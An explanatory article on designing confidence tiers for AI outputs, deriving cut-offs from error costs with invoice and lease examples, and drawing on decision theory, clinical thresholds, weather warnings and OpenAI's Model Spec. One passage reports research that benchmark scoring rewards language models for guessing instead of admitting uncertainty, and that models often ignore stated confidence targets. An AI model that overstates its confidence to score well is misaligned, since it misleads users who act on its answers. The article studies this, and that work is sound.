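# Confidence tiers for AI outputs: when to use a few action-linked levels instead of probabilities

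## What a confidence tier is and what it is for

A confidence tier is one of a few ordered levels, such as high, medium and low, that an AI system shows its user in place of a numerical confidence. Confidence here means the system's own estimate of the probability that an output is correct. Systems that answer questions, read documents or label images all get some outputs wrong, and the wrong ones often look just like the right ones. Whoever has to act on the outputs therefore needs some way to tell which ones to check. A designer can show them the number itself or only the tier it falls into.

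A tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice a lease requires. The assistant reads the lease and concludes with 87% confidence that the answer is 60 days. It could report this in four ways.

| What the tenant sees | What the tenant learns | What the tenant does not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "60 days (87% likely to be correct)" | The estimated chance of an error, about one in eight | Whether one in eight is low enough to act on |
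| "I think it's 60 days" | That there is some doubt | How much doubt, and what to do about it |
| "60 days. Confidence: medium" | Where the answer ranks among the levels | Where "medium" begins and ends, and what to do about it |
| "60 days. Check the lease before you give notice" | What to do next | How likely an error is, and what cost of error the advice assumes |

The percentage is useful to a tenant who knows how bad a mistake would be and is willing to weigh that against the chance of one. The instruction spares the tenant that work because the designer has already done it, using a guess about how bad a mistake would be. A tenant who is just curious about the lease may therefore get the same advice as one who is about to hand back the keys. The hedging phrase and the label give neither a probability nor an action, although someone who sees many answers marked "medium" and finds out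 how they turned out can learn roughly how often such answers are wrong.

### The basic terms, with numbers

A confidence of 80% applies to a group of answers as well as to a single one. If an assistant gives 200 answers at 80% confidence, about 160 should be right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so an assistant that gets 160 right is well calibrated at that level. If only 120 are right, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 points.

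Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. An assistant that gets 70 of 100 answers right and attaches 70% to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which 30 to check. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, regardless of the numbers used. One measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. This assistant scores 50%, no better than chance. An assistant that gives 55% to every correct answer and 50% to every incorrect one scores 100%. It is still badly calibrated, because its answers at 55% are always right and its answers at 50% are always wrong.

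This difference matters for tiers because relabelling can fix poor calibration if the answers are ranked correctly, but it can't add discrimination that the confidence scores lack. A designer who has tested the second assistant can set a threshold at 52% and separate its right answers from its wrong ones without error. No threshold would do this for the first assistant.

A cut-off is the confidence value at which one tier ends and the next begins, so three tiers need two cut-offs. If these are 60% and 90%, and a value exactly on a cut-off belongs to the tier above it, the lease answer at 87% falls in the middle tier.

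Every set of tiers replaces exact probabilities with a small number of bins, which is called coarsening. Suppose the confidence is calibrated and the middle tier runs from 60% to 90%. Answers at 61% and 89% then land in the same tier, though those at 61% are wrong more than three times as often. Answers at 89% and 91% land in different tiers, though they hardly differ. If the middle tier holds 50 answers at 65% and 50 at 85%, its overall accuracy is 75%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

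### How likely, and on how much evidence

People use the word "confidence" to mean either the probability that an answer is right or the amount of evidence behind that probability. One can be high while the other is low.

Suppose the developer of the lease assistant has tested it on 1,000 questions about notice periods, of which it got 870 right, and on only eight about subletting, of which it got seven right. The success rates are almost the same, 87% and 87.5%. But if the assistant failed one additional test on each topic, the first rate would fall to 86.9% and the second to 77.8%. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for the true success rate runs from about 85% to 89% for notice periods and from about 53% to 98% for subletting.

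When a tenant must act now on one answer and knows the consequences of each choice, only the probability matters, so an 87% probability should carry the same weight even if the evidence behind it is thin. The amount of evidence matters for other decisions, such as whether to run more tests before anyone relies on the subletting tier, or how quickly to revise the tier after a failure. One user will read a "low confidence" label as "probably wrong" and another as "hardly tested", and these call for different responses. It is best to use "confidence" only for the probability and to note separately when the evidence is thin.

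### Labels, actions and stakes

A label-only tier, such as "medium", gives users a rank and leaves them to decide what to do. Two tenants who see "medium" may do opposite things without misreading it. In an action-linked tier, the designer defines each level by what the user should do with the output: use it, check it or discard it. "Medium" might then become "check the lease". Both kinds of tier can use the same two cut-offs and differ only in the wording the user sees.

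Action-linked tiers are also easier to test than labels like "medium". A tester can count how many "use" answers were false and how many "check" answers were right, but can't show that "medium" was a mistake until someone has stated what it commits the system to. The drawback, as the table shows, is that advice about what to do depends on assumptions about the person who will act on it, while a probability does not.

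Those assumptions show up in the cut-offs. A fixed tier has the same cut-offs for every task, while the cut-offs of a stakes-adjusted tier move with the cost of an error in the task at hand. If the tenant wants the notice period for a rough household budget, an error costs a few minutes, and "use" might reasonably begin at 70%. If the tenant is about to end the lease, and a wrong date means two more months of rent, it might begin at 97%. The answer at 87% is then fit to use in one case and needs a check in the other. A fixed cut-off at 90% yields "check" both times, which wastes effort on the budget. (How far a cut-off should move depends on what an error costs compared with what a check costs.)

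Still, there are good reasons to use fixed tiers. Users can learn how reliable "use" is, because it always stands for at least 90%, and testers can pool answers from all tasks to check whether that holds. Under stakes-adjusted tiers, "use" may stand for 70% on one task and 97% on another. These tiers fit the advice to the task, but only if the system knows the task, and often it does not. A tenant may ask the lease assistant a question without saying what the answer is for.

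### What developers ask of their own models

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to decide how a model should express doubt when no designer has specified any tiers. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The decision depends on how uncertain the model is and how badly a wrong answer could affect the user, from slight embarrassment to serious financial or physical harm, with more explicit expressions of doubt when the stakes are high.

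This is close to the reasoning behind an action-linked, stakes-adjusted tier. The model can leave out doubt that wouldn't change what the user does. The words "or should" widen the rule, since a user inclined to ignore a warning about a drug dose ought to get the warning anyway. But the stakes part of the rule has the same problem as the lease assistant, because OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the Spec that the model rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values or context.

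The Spec says that by default the model should use conversational language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals, unless the user or the developer of an application asks for them. The only reason it gives is that doubt should come across naturally. Its sample phrases for a model with no leading guess are "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". For a model whose leading guess has a "decent likelihood of being wrong", they are "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". Together with an unhedged answer, these make three ordered levels, which are effectively confidence tiers, though the Spec doesn't call them that.

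These phrases are tiers without cut-offs. A "decent likelihood" of error could be 15% or 45%, and a user who reads "I think" cannot tell which. "It might be" is arguably weaker than "I believe", yet both are in the same group. The Spec also has phrases such as "If my sources are correct" and "If my information is up to date", which give a cause of doubt but not its degree. Knowing the cause can be very useful. A tenant who is told that the lease on file may be an old copy knows to look for the newer one, which the word "check" alone would not have told them.

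In some of the Spec's worked examples, the approved reply recommends an action. One concerns the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a short program can compute but a model is unlikely to have memorized. The approved reply admits the doubt, offers no hash and recommends a dedicated tool. In another, the model has written a poem to a strict syllable count, and the approved reply suggests that the user double-check the count. The Spec also slightly marks down needless doubt, such as putting "If I remember correctly" before the correct hash of "hello", which is widespread on the web.

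OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A model can't reach the best outcome if it always hedges, but it risks the worst if it never does. How sure it must be before it drops the hedge depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one. The ranking doesn't include that difference, so it is compatible with a threshold of 60% or 99%.

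The default against percentages does not apply to quantities inside the answer. When the question is how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the Spec accepts "over 100" or a range of 100 to 150 but rejects an exact 127. The range shows that the figure is imprecise without stating the probability that the true figure lies within it.

All of this is a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so a developer can ask for percentages or three fixed labels instead. The Spec also describes intended behavior, which current models may not yet match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is usually zero to three months ahead of the models, and lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviors that often need different training techniques. Until someone measures how often a model's "I think" answers are right, the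 phrase is only weak evidence of how likely an answer is to be right.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on 29 October 2026 as a reorganization around five values. One of these combines honesty and transparency, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. However, the October revision retired most of the detailed style guidance, and the default against percentages is a rule about wording, so a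 designer who relies on it should cite the October 2025 version and check the current text.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On confidence, Anthropic's more general demand may be stricter than OpenAI's rules, because a tester can compare the confidence the model expressed, in whatever words, with its record of right and wrong answers.

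### What a designer has to decide

A working set of tiers needs more than a general request for honest doubt. The designer of the lease assistant would do best to start with the actions open to the tenant, since two tiers that call for the same action might as well be one. The tenant may be able to check the clause in the lease or phone the landlord, or may only be able to use the answer or ignore it. The available actions and how serious an error would be then determine where the cut-offs go and whether they should change from task to task.

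The designer separately chooses whether to show the tenant the instruction alone or with "87%" beside it. The confidence estimate might be a percentage that the model states when asked, the rate of agreement among repeated answers to the same question, or the output of a second program trained to predict errors. Before any tenant relies on the tiers, the designer should set the standards they must meet: what share of "use" answers may be false, on which kinds of lease, and how many of the tenants who see "check the lease" must open it.

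## Setting the cut-offs from the cost of errors

A cut-off belongs at the confidence where two actions have the same average loss. To find it, a designer lists what the user can do with an output, assigns a loss to each action's possible outcomes, and calculates each action's average loss at a given confidence.

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to read supplier invoices and pick out items such as the amount due. For each item, a clerk can accept the system's reading, check it against the invoice, or ignore it and redo the item by hand. An uncaught error costs the firm 200 euros on average, mostly in wrong payments and the time it takes to recover them. A check costs 4 euros, and we assume for now that it finds every error. Redoing an item costs 20 euros, and the clerk must also redo any item that fails a check.

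If the confidence p is calibrated, the average costs are:

- use: 200 × (1 − p)
- check: 4 + 20 × (1 − p)
- redo by hand: 20

| Confidence | Use | Check | Redo by hand | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 4.20 | 20 | Use |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 20 | Check |
| 0.40 | 120.00 | 16.00 | 20 | Check |
| 0.10 | 180.00 | 22.00 | 20 | Redo |

Suppose an error costs 200, a check costs 4 and redoing the work costs 20, and let p be the probability that the output is correct. Using the output and checking it cost the same when 180 × (1 − p) = 4, so using it is cheaper when p is above 1 − 4/(200 − 20), or about 0.978. Checking and redoing cost the same when 20 × p = 4, so checking is cheaper when p is above 4/20 = 0.20. For an error cost E, a check cost C and a redo cost R, the upper cut-off is 1 − C/(E − R) and the lower one is C/R.

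The middle tier is very wide. An item at 0.40 is more likely wrong than right, yet still worth checking, because the clerk spends 4 for a 40% chance of saving 20. The tier exists only when a check costs less than 18. At 18, the two cut-offs meet at 0.90. At any higher cost, the clerk should never check, and should instead use items above 0.90 and redo those below.

### How far the cut-offs move

The upper cut-off falls to 0.90 if an undetected error costs 60 and rises to 0.998 if it costs 2,000. The lower cut-off stays at 0.20 in both cases because a check that finds every error leaves none undetected.

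Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only 80% of errors, a wrong item that is checked costs 20 four times in five and 200 once in five, an average of 56. The expected cost of checking is then 4 + 56 × (1 − p), and the upper cut-off becomes 1 − 4/(200 − 56), about 0.972.

| Cost of an undetected error | Perfect check: check above | Perfect check: use above | 80% check: check above | 80% check: use above |
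| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.875 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.978 | 0.71 | 0.972 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

The weaker check hardly changes the upper cut-off, but it raises the lower one from 0.20 to 0.71 at an error cost of 200, and to 0.96 at 2,000. A doubtful item is still doubtful after passing a check that misses some errors, so redoing it becomes cheaper than checking it. A designer who assumes that clerks catch everything will get the "use" tier about right but send far too many bad items to "check".

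A small mistake in a cut-off adds little cost. With a perfect check and an error cost of 200, using an item that the clerk should have checked adds an average cost of 180 times the difference between the cut-off and the item's confidence. At a confidence of 0.97, that is 1.40 per item. Underestimating the error cost by a factor of ten can add much more. If the true cost is 2,000, using an item at 0.98 costs 40 on average, while checking it would have cost 4.40.

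Commercial systems leave most of the choice of cut-offs to the customer. Rossum, which sells invoice-reading software, set the default cut-off for exporting a field without review at 0.975, in a feature it now marks as deprecated. On the costs above, that default is right if an undetected error costs 180. Customers could also set a separate cut-off for each field, which makes sense because a wrong account number does more damage than a wrong reference. The 0.975 cut-off means an error rate of at most 2.5% for single fields, although Rossum described it as the rate among exported documents. If errors are independent, a document with ten fields, all at the cut-off, has about a 78% chance of being entirely right.

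AWS's *Best Practices* for Textract, Amazon's document reader, sets the cut-off as low as 50% for archives of handwritten notes and at 90% or higher for financial decisions. If a check costs 4 and redoing the work costs 20, cut-offs of 50% and 90% correspond to error costs of 28 and 60 respectively. A firm that loses 200 on a wrong payment should start with a cut-off well above 90%.

### Reject rules and treatment thresholds

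The same method appears in a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, which gives an optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should refuse to classify an example. If an error costs 1, a refusal costs c, and the classification is correct with probability p, then classifying costs 1 − p on average, and the system should classify only when p exceeds 1 − c. In the invoice example without checks, a refusal means redoing the item, so c is 20/200 and the cut-off is 0.90, as before.

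Chow's rule doesn't require a precise probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the decision depends only on whether p is above 0.8. Finding that p is also above 0.88 or 0.96 wouldn't change the decision. This is the basic theoretical case for tiers, although it applies only to users whose costs match the cut-off.

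The rule still needs the estimated probability to fall on the correct side of the cut-off, and it often doesn't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data. For example, at a stated confidence of 0.98, an invoice reader might be right on 98% of printed totals but only 93% of handwritten ones. A single cut-off at 0.978 would then accept handwritten totals that need a check. The designer can recalibrate the two groups separately or give each its own cut-off.

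The costs may also be unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) handles this by limiting the share of cases that the system may reject. If clerks have time to check 150 of every 1,000 invoices, for example, they could check the 150 with the lowest confidence. This limit still implies a cost for each undetected error. If the 150th invoice has a confidence of 0.95, the firm is acting as though an undetected error costs 100, and someone can ask the manager whether that is plausible.

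Medical researchers arrived at the same arithmetic separately. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a recent paper, restates the threshold as l/(l + b), where l is what a healthy patient loses from treatment and b is what a sick patient gains. If the gain is nine times the loss, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%.

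Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a test, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing, and in between the test result decides. The invoice example has the same three actions and two cut-offs, with the check in place of the test. The thresholds depend on the accuracy and risks of the test as well as on the treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both thresholds for an imperfect test by splitting the single treatment threshold in two.

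A test is worth doing only if its result could change what the doctor does. In an example from the National Academies Press, the probability of heart disease is 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. If the treatment threshold is 0.50, the doctor will treat either way and can skip the test. Similarly, a "check" tier is pointless if the user will do the same thing whatever the check finds.

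The medical formula also gives the invoice cut-offs. Compared with checking, using a correct item saves 4, and using a wrong one loses 176 (the 200 for the error, less the 24 that a check and a redo would have cost). The cut-off is 176/(176 + 4), which is 0.978 again. The designer therefore needs only the ratio of the loss to the saving, which here is 44 to 1.

### Explicit confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the tests that developers use to score language models. Most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence target, t, and the scoring rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points,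 a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

A model with probability p of being right scores on average p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore scores better than silence, which scores 0, exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2 printed for t = 0.75 in the 2025 paper is an error.) A penalty of 9 also matches the choice between using and redoing an invoice item, where a wrong reading loses 180, nine times the 20 that a correct one saves.

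Other scoring rules create the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is p − t. The later *Nature* version of the Kalai work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, on the grounds that this is easier to understand.

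Kalai and colleagues don't say what t should be. They write that the penalty should ideally reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A test can use an arbitrary t as long as the question states it, since the same rule then applies to every model. But the designer of an invoice reader can't pick t arbitrarily, because the firm pays for the errors.

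The designer also can't assume the model will apply t if it is written into the prompt. The *Nature* version tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on mathematics, medicine and science questions and found that they almost never abstained, even as the stated penalty rose from 1 to 100.

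A model that abstains more is not necessarily following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a target of t = 0.75, an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the increase in abstention came from the wording of the instruction rather than the target.

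A safer arrangement is to get a confidence from the model and let ordinary software compare it with the cut-off. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models would have scored significantly better if they had acted on the confidence they themselves stated. The comparison is only as good as the calibration, however. When Moon calibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the cut-off to another, the result at 0.75 was worse than with the "I abstain" line alone. (Developers can also train models on confidence targets.)

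### When the costs are hard to state

The lease assistant's problem, not knowing the stakes, is a common one: the *Nature* version concedes that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. If the designer at least knows the mix of tasks, the formula needs only the average error cost. Suppose an undetected error costs 60 on nine invoices in ten and 2,000 on the tenth, and the system can't tell which is which. The average is 254 and the cut-off 0.983. Averaging the two cut-offs instead would give 0.91, which is much too low, because the rare expensive errors dominate the bill. (This assumes that errors are equally likely on both kinds of invoice.)

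The amount due on an invoice shows what is at stake, but the system reading the invoice may misread that amount. If it reads 40,000 as 400, it gets the payment wrong and also classifies the invoice as low-stakes, so the invoice skips the check meant for large payments. The estimate of the stakes should come from another source, such as the purchase order or the supplier's earlier invoices.

Users doing the same task can also have different stakes, just as patients can weigh the same side effects differently. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward to set two thresholds. Above the upper one, doctors should recommend a treatment whatever the patient prefers, and below the lower one, they should advise against it. Between them, the patient's preferences can decide. An invoice service whose customers have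 error costs from 60 to 2,000 could do the same. "Use" above 0.998 and "check" just below 0.90 would suit all of them. In between, the right action depends on the customer, so the service should ask for the customer's costs or show the probability. A single cut-off would be wrong for some customers, and the resulting cost would depend on how many items fall between the two thresholds.

The method is also hard to apply to irreversible harm, because it can set a cut-off too high for any ordinary test to confirm. If a designer enters an error cost of 1,000,000, for example, the formula returns a cut-off of 0.999996, which allows 4 errors in a million. When a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so confirming that it meets this cut-off takes around 750,000 error-free trials. The 0.978 cut-off takes about 135. Where designers can't gather enough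 evidence, they should leave out the "use" tier. It may be better still to make the harm reversible, for instance by holding large payments for a day before the money leaves.

Average cost is also a poor guide to losses the firm couldn't survive. It treats one loss of 2,000,000 as equal to 10,000 losses of 200, but only the first may close the business.

Caution sometimes calls for a lower cut-off. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts chemotherapy, where doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start, with malaria, which they may treat even when it is not very likely because an untreated case can kill quickly. If an AI system flags a possible gas leak, dismissing a correct warning is the mistake that can't be undone, so "act on this" should start at a low confidence.

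Agents carry out many steps without a person in between, and confidence in the result falls with each step. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Suppose the result is an invoice entry with the costs above, and any wrong step spoils it. Confidence is 0.980 after two steps and 0.970 after three, already below the 0.978 cut-off. To finish all twenty steps above the cut-off, the agent would need about a 99.9% chance of getting each one right.

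Most of an agent's mistakes do no damage until it acts on the world, so the natural place for a check is just before it sends the money or the email, rather than after every third step. That check uses the confidence in the whole chain of steps up to that point. But if the second step was wrong, a check this late leaves a lot of work to redo. When later steps take a lot of time or money, the cost of an error in an early step should include the wasted work, which raises the cut-off for that step.

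### Who should set the costs

When a firm uses an invoice reader, its finance manager should set the error cost, because the manager knows roughly how a wrong payment would affect the firm and is responsible for it. The developer knows how often the reader is wrong, but not what an error does to a particular firm. The developer should supply measured error rates and a default cut-off, such as 0.975, and state the error costs that the default assumes so that the manager can judge whether it suits the firm.

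Few managers can readily say what an error costs. Doctors also find it hard to weigh errors. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts, and notes that the threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how each clinician and patient weighs the risks. An easier question for a manager is how many correct items they would have clerks check to catch one error. An answer of 44 gives the 0.978 cut-off, and an answer of 9 gives 0.90.

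The person who sets the costs may not bear them. If a firm underpays a supplier and doesn't hear about it for a month, it may count that as a minor error, but a small supplier could miss payroll as a result. The manager setting the costs has every reason to leave out that harm, and the formula won't correct the omission. Where errors affect outsiders, they or someone acting for them should have a say in the figure, and the firm should at least record it so that others can dispute it.

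### Should the label move with the stakes?

The formulas can set the tiers for each error cost, and a fixed tier costs money whenever the stakes vary. If the "use" tier always starts at 0.978, a clerk checks an item at 0.95 on an invoice where an error costs 60. The check costs 5 on average, while using the item would have cost 3. The loss is larger when an item at 0.99 goes through unchecked on an invoice where an error costs 2,000, at an average cost of 20 instead of 4.20 for a check.

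The drawback of adjusting the cut-offs, as in the lease example, is that the label no longer shows how likely the output is to be right. A large invoice may be labelled "Check" even though its amount is 99.7% likely to be right. A clerk who takes the label to mean "probably wrong" will lose faith in the system after a few hundred checks that find almost nothing.

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, colours its warnings yellow, amber or red according to both the likely impact of the weather and how likely that impact is. According to its page *When and why do we issue weather warnings*, yellow means checking the forecast details and taking steps to limit the impact, amber means changing plans, and red means acting immediately to stay safe. Its *Weather warnings guide* says people need to read the warning itself because yellow and amber each cover a range of impacts and likelihoods.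 *How are weather warnings categorised* explains that each warning also comes with a grid that plots likelihood against impact, so the colour can change with the stakes while the likelihood is still shown separately.

Forecasters are meant to judge likelihood and severity separately. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested whether they do. They ran two online studies with weather professionals in Southeast Asia, using a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Participants read about a possible impact of heavy rain or flooding, with its likelihood given as a range such as 10–30%, and clicked the cell for the warning they would issue. Because the range already settled the likelihood and severity had its own axis, forecasters who kept the two separate would have chosen the same likelihood level however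 severe the impact was.

In the pilot study, participants in the Philippines (37 people) gave higher likelihood levels to more severe impacts, but those in Indonesia (113 people) did not. In the main study, which had 213 participants in four countries, the effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. The reversal in Indonesia and the Philippines is a reason for caution about the size of the effect and where it holds. The main study's Malaysian and Philippine groups were small (23 and 32 people), both took the survey in English, and the Philippine recruitment email had mistakenly disclosed the research questions.

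The results were more consistent when the researchers used each participant's own rating of severity. In every country and in both studies, forecasters chose a higher likelihood level when they judged an impact to be more severe. This analysis was exploratory, and it can't show which judgement influenced the other.

Most of the forecasters did not endorse the practice. When asked directly whether they would raise the likelihood level for a more severe impact, between 17% and 32% said they would, depending on the country, and their answers did not predict what they had done in the main task. The same forecasters also translated finished warnings back into percentages, and overall they gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones at the same likelihood level. *Communicating Environmental Risks*, an earlier set of experiments, found the same effect in people reading phrases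 such as "unlikely". So severity can inflate a likelihood both when the forecaster picks the category and when someone reads it. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) call this build-up the probability escalation effect in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*.

Liefgreen and colleagues argue that forecasts would ideally be calibrated and free of this effect, because people have different thresholds for acting and each needs the real likelihood. But they note that forecasts are not perfectly calibrated, and when underestimating a disaster is much worse than overestimating it, leaning upwards protects people. Forecasts could also lean downwards, they add, because a false red warning is expensive. The effect may also come partly from ordinary language, because severe events are rare and a 40% chance can count as high for something that usually has a 20% chance.

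The protective argument for overstating a likelihood is strong when the audience sees only that likelihood and might not realize how bad the event would be. It is weak for a system that already sets its cut-offs from the cost of errors, because overstating the chance of an error then counts the stakes twice. On an invoice where an error costs 2,000, an item at 0.999 has an expected cost of 2.00 if used and 4.02 if checked, so using it is cheaper. If the system lowers its confidence to 0.997 because the invoice is large, the expected cost of using the item appears to be 6.00, and the clerk checks it unnecessarily.

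So the stakes should change the recommended action but not the reported likelihood. The invoice reader can compute its confidence without using the stakes, then choose the action from the costs and show both: "99% likely to be correct. Check anyway because the payment is large." If the likelihood is shown as a tier, its cut-offs should be the same on every invoice so that a tester can still compare it with the record. A firm whose errors all cost about the same can leave out the separate action, because its fixed and stakes-adjusted cut-offs would be the same.

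## When a few tiers are enough and when a number is worth more

A user who faces one decision and knows the loss from each outcome never needs more tiers than there are actions. At confidence p, an action's average loss is p times its loss when the output is right plus (1 − p) times its loss when the output is wrong. Plotted against p, this is a straight line, and the best action at any confidence is the one with the lowest line. Two straight lines cross at most once, so each action is best over one unbroken range of confidence or over none. With k actions there are therefore at most k ranges, separated by at most k − 1 cut-offs.

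If the tiers match these ranges, knowing the tier is enough to choose the best action. On an invoice where an error costs 200, a clerk should redo items with less than a 20% chance of being correct, check those up to 97.8% and use the rest. A clerk who sees "check" and one who sees "63%" will both check the item, so showing the percentage doesn't lower the firm's average cost.

A few tiers are enough only if the cut-offs suit the user's own costs and the user decides on each output separately, has no other evidence about it, and won't need the confidence again. An invoice service can easily fail to meet any one of these conditions.

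### Customers with different costs

Suppose half the items have a calibrated confidence of 0.99 and half have 0.92, and the service puts them all in one tier. Customers know that items in this tier are right 95.5% of the time. The table gives the average cost per item for four customers when a check costs 4 and finds every error.

| Cost of an error | With one tier | With the numbers | Loss from the tier |
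| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Use all: 2.70 | Use all: 2.70 | 0 |
| 100 | Use all: 4.50 | Use the 0.99s, check the 0.92s: 3.30 | 1.20 |
| 200 | Check all: 4.90 | Use the 0.99s, check the 0.92s: 3.80 | 1.10 |
| 2,000 | Check all: 4.90 | Check all: 4.90 | 0 |

The customers with error costs of 60 and 2,000 lose nothing from pooling, because they would treat both groups of items alike anyway. The loss falls on firms whose cut-off lies between 0.92 and 0.99, which means an error cost between 70 and 420. It peaks at about 1.56 per item for a firm with an error cost of about 109, which is indifferent between using the pooled items and checking them.

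One more cut-off, anywhere between 0.92 and 0.99, would remove the loss for everybody. But real confidence scores take many values, so each kind of customer needs a separate upper cut-off. Customers with error costs of 60, 200 and 2,000 share the lower cut-off but have three different upper ones. That makes five tiers, and in two of them the right action depends on the customer. The service would do better to keep the score inside the system and let software apply each customer's cut-offs, so that every clerk sees three tiers.

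### What an ideal user gains from the number

In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one source of information about an unknown fact is at least as good as another for every ideal decision-maker, however bad each kind of mistake would be for them. This is true exactly when someone with no further knowledge could produce the second source's messages from the first's, by merging them or scrambling them at random. Anyone can merge "99%" and "92%" into "high". An ideal user who has the numbers can therefore work out the tiers and act on those, so they never do better with tiers alone.

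The theorem also shows that if neither source can be turned into the other, each is better for some users. A designer choosing between three tiers from a strong model and exact percentages from a weak one may therefore find that neither suits every user.

Weather forecasters have long studied a similar problem. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C to protect against bad weather, such as ice on a road, or risk losing L. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Checking an invoice item is a similar form of protection, and the cut-off of 0.978 corresponds to a C/L of about 0.022.

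In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy used this cost-loss model to compare probabilities with categorical forecasts, which give only a yes or a no. He showed that fully reliable (calibrated) probabilities are worth more than categorical forecasts at every ratio of C to L. (The invoice customers at 60 and 2,000 only break even, because neither number would change what they do.) Unreliable probabilities can be worth less to some users, but in the real and hypothetical forecasts Murphy examined, moderately unreliable ones were still worth more to most users, if not all.

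Richardson gives the example of forecasting, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain will fall in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, which runs the weather model many times from slightly different starting points, helped a much wider range of users. Part of that gain comes from the extra runs rather than the format, so it is fairer to compare formats using the ensemble alone. In that comparison, each fixed threshold still helped a narrower range of users than letting users choose their own.

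Murphy's warning about unreliable probabilities matters for AI systems. Suppose the difference between 0.99 and 0.92 is noise, and both groups of invoice items are right 95.5% of the time. A firm with an error cost of 200 that trusts the numbers will use the "0.99" items at an average cost of 9.00 and check the others at 4.90. It pays 6.95 an item overall, compared with 4.90 under a single tier. Trusting the numbers therefore costs this firm an extra 2.05 an item if they are noise, against a saving of 1.10 if they are right. The numbers start to save money when the items marked 0.99 are right more than 97.8% of the time, which is the firm's own cut-off.

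### Other evidence, several outputs and later decisions

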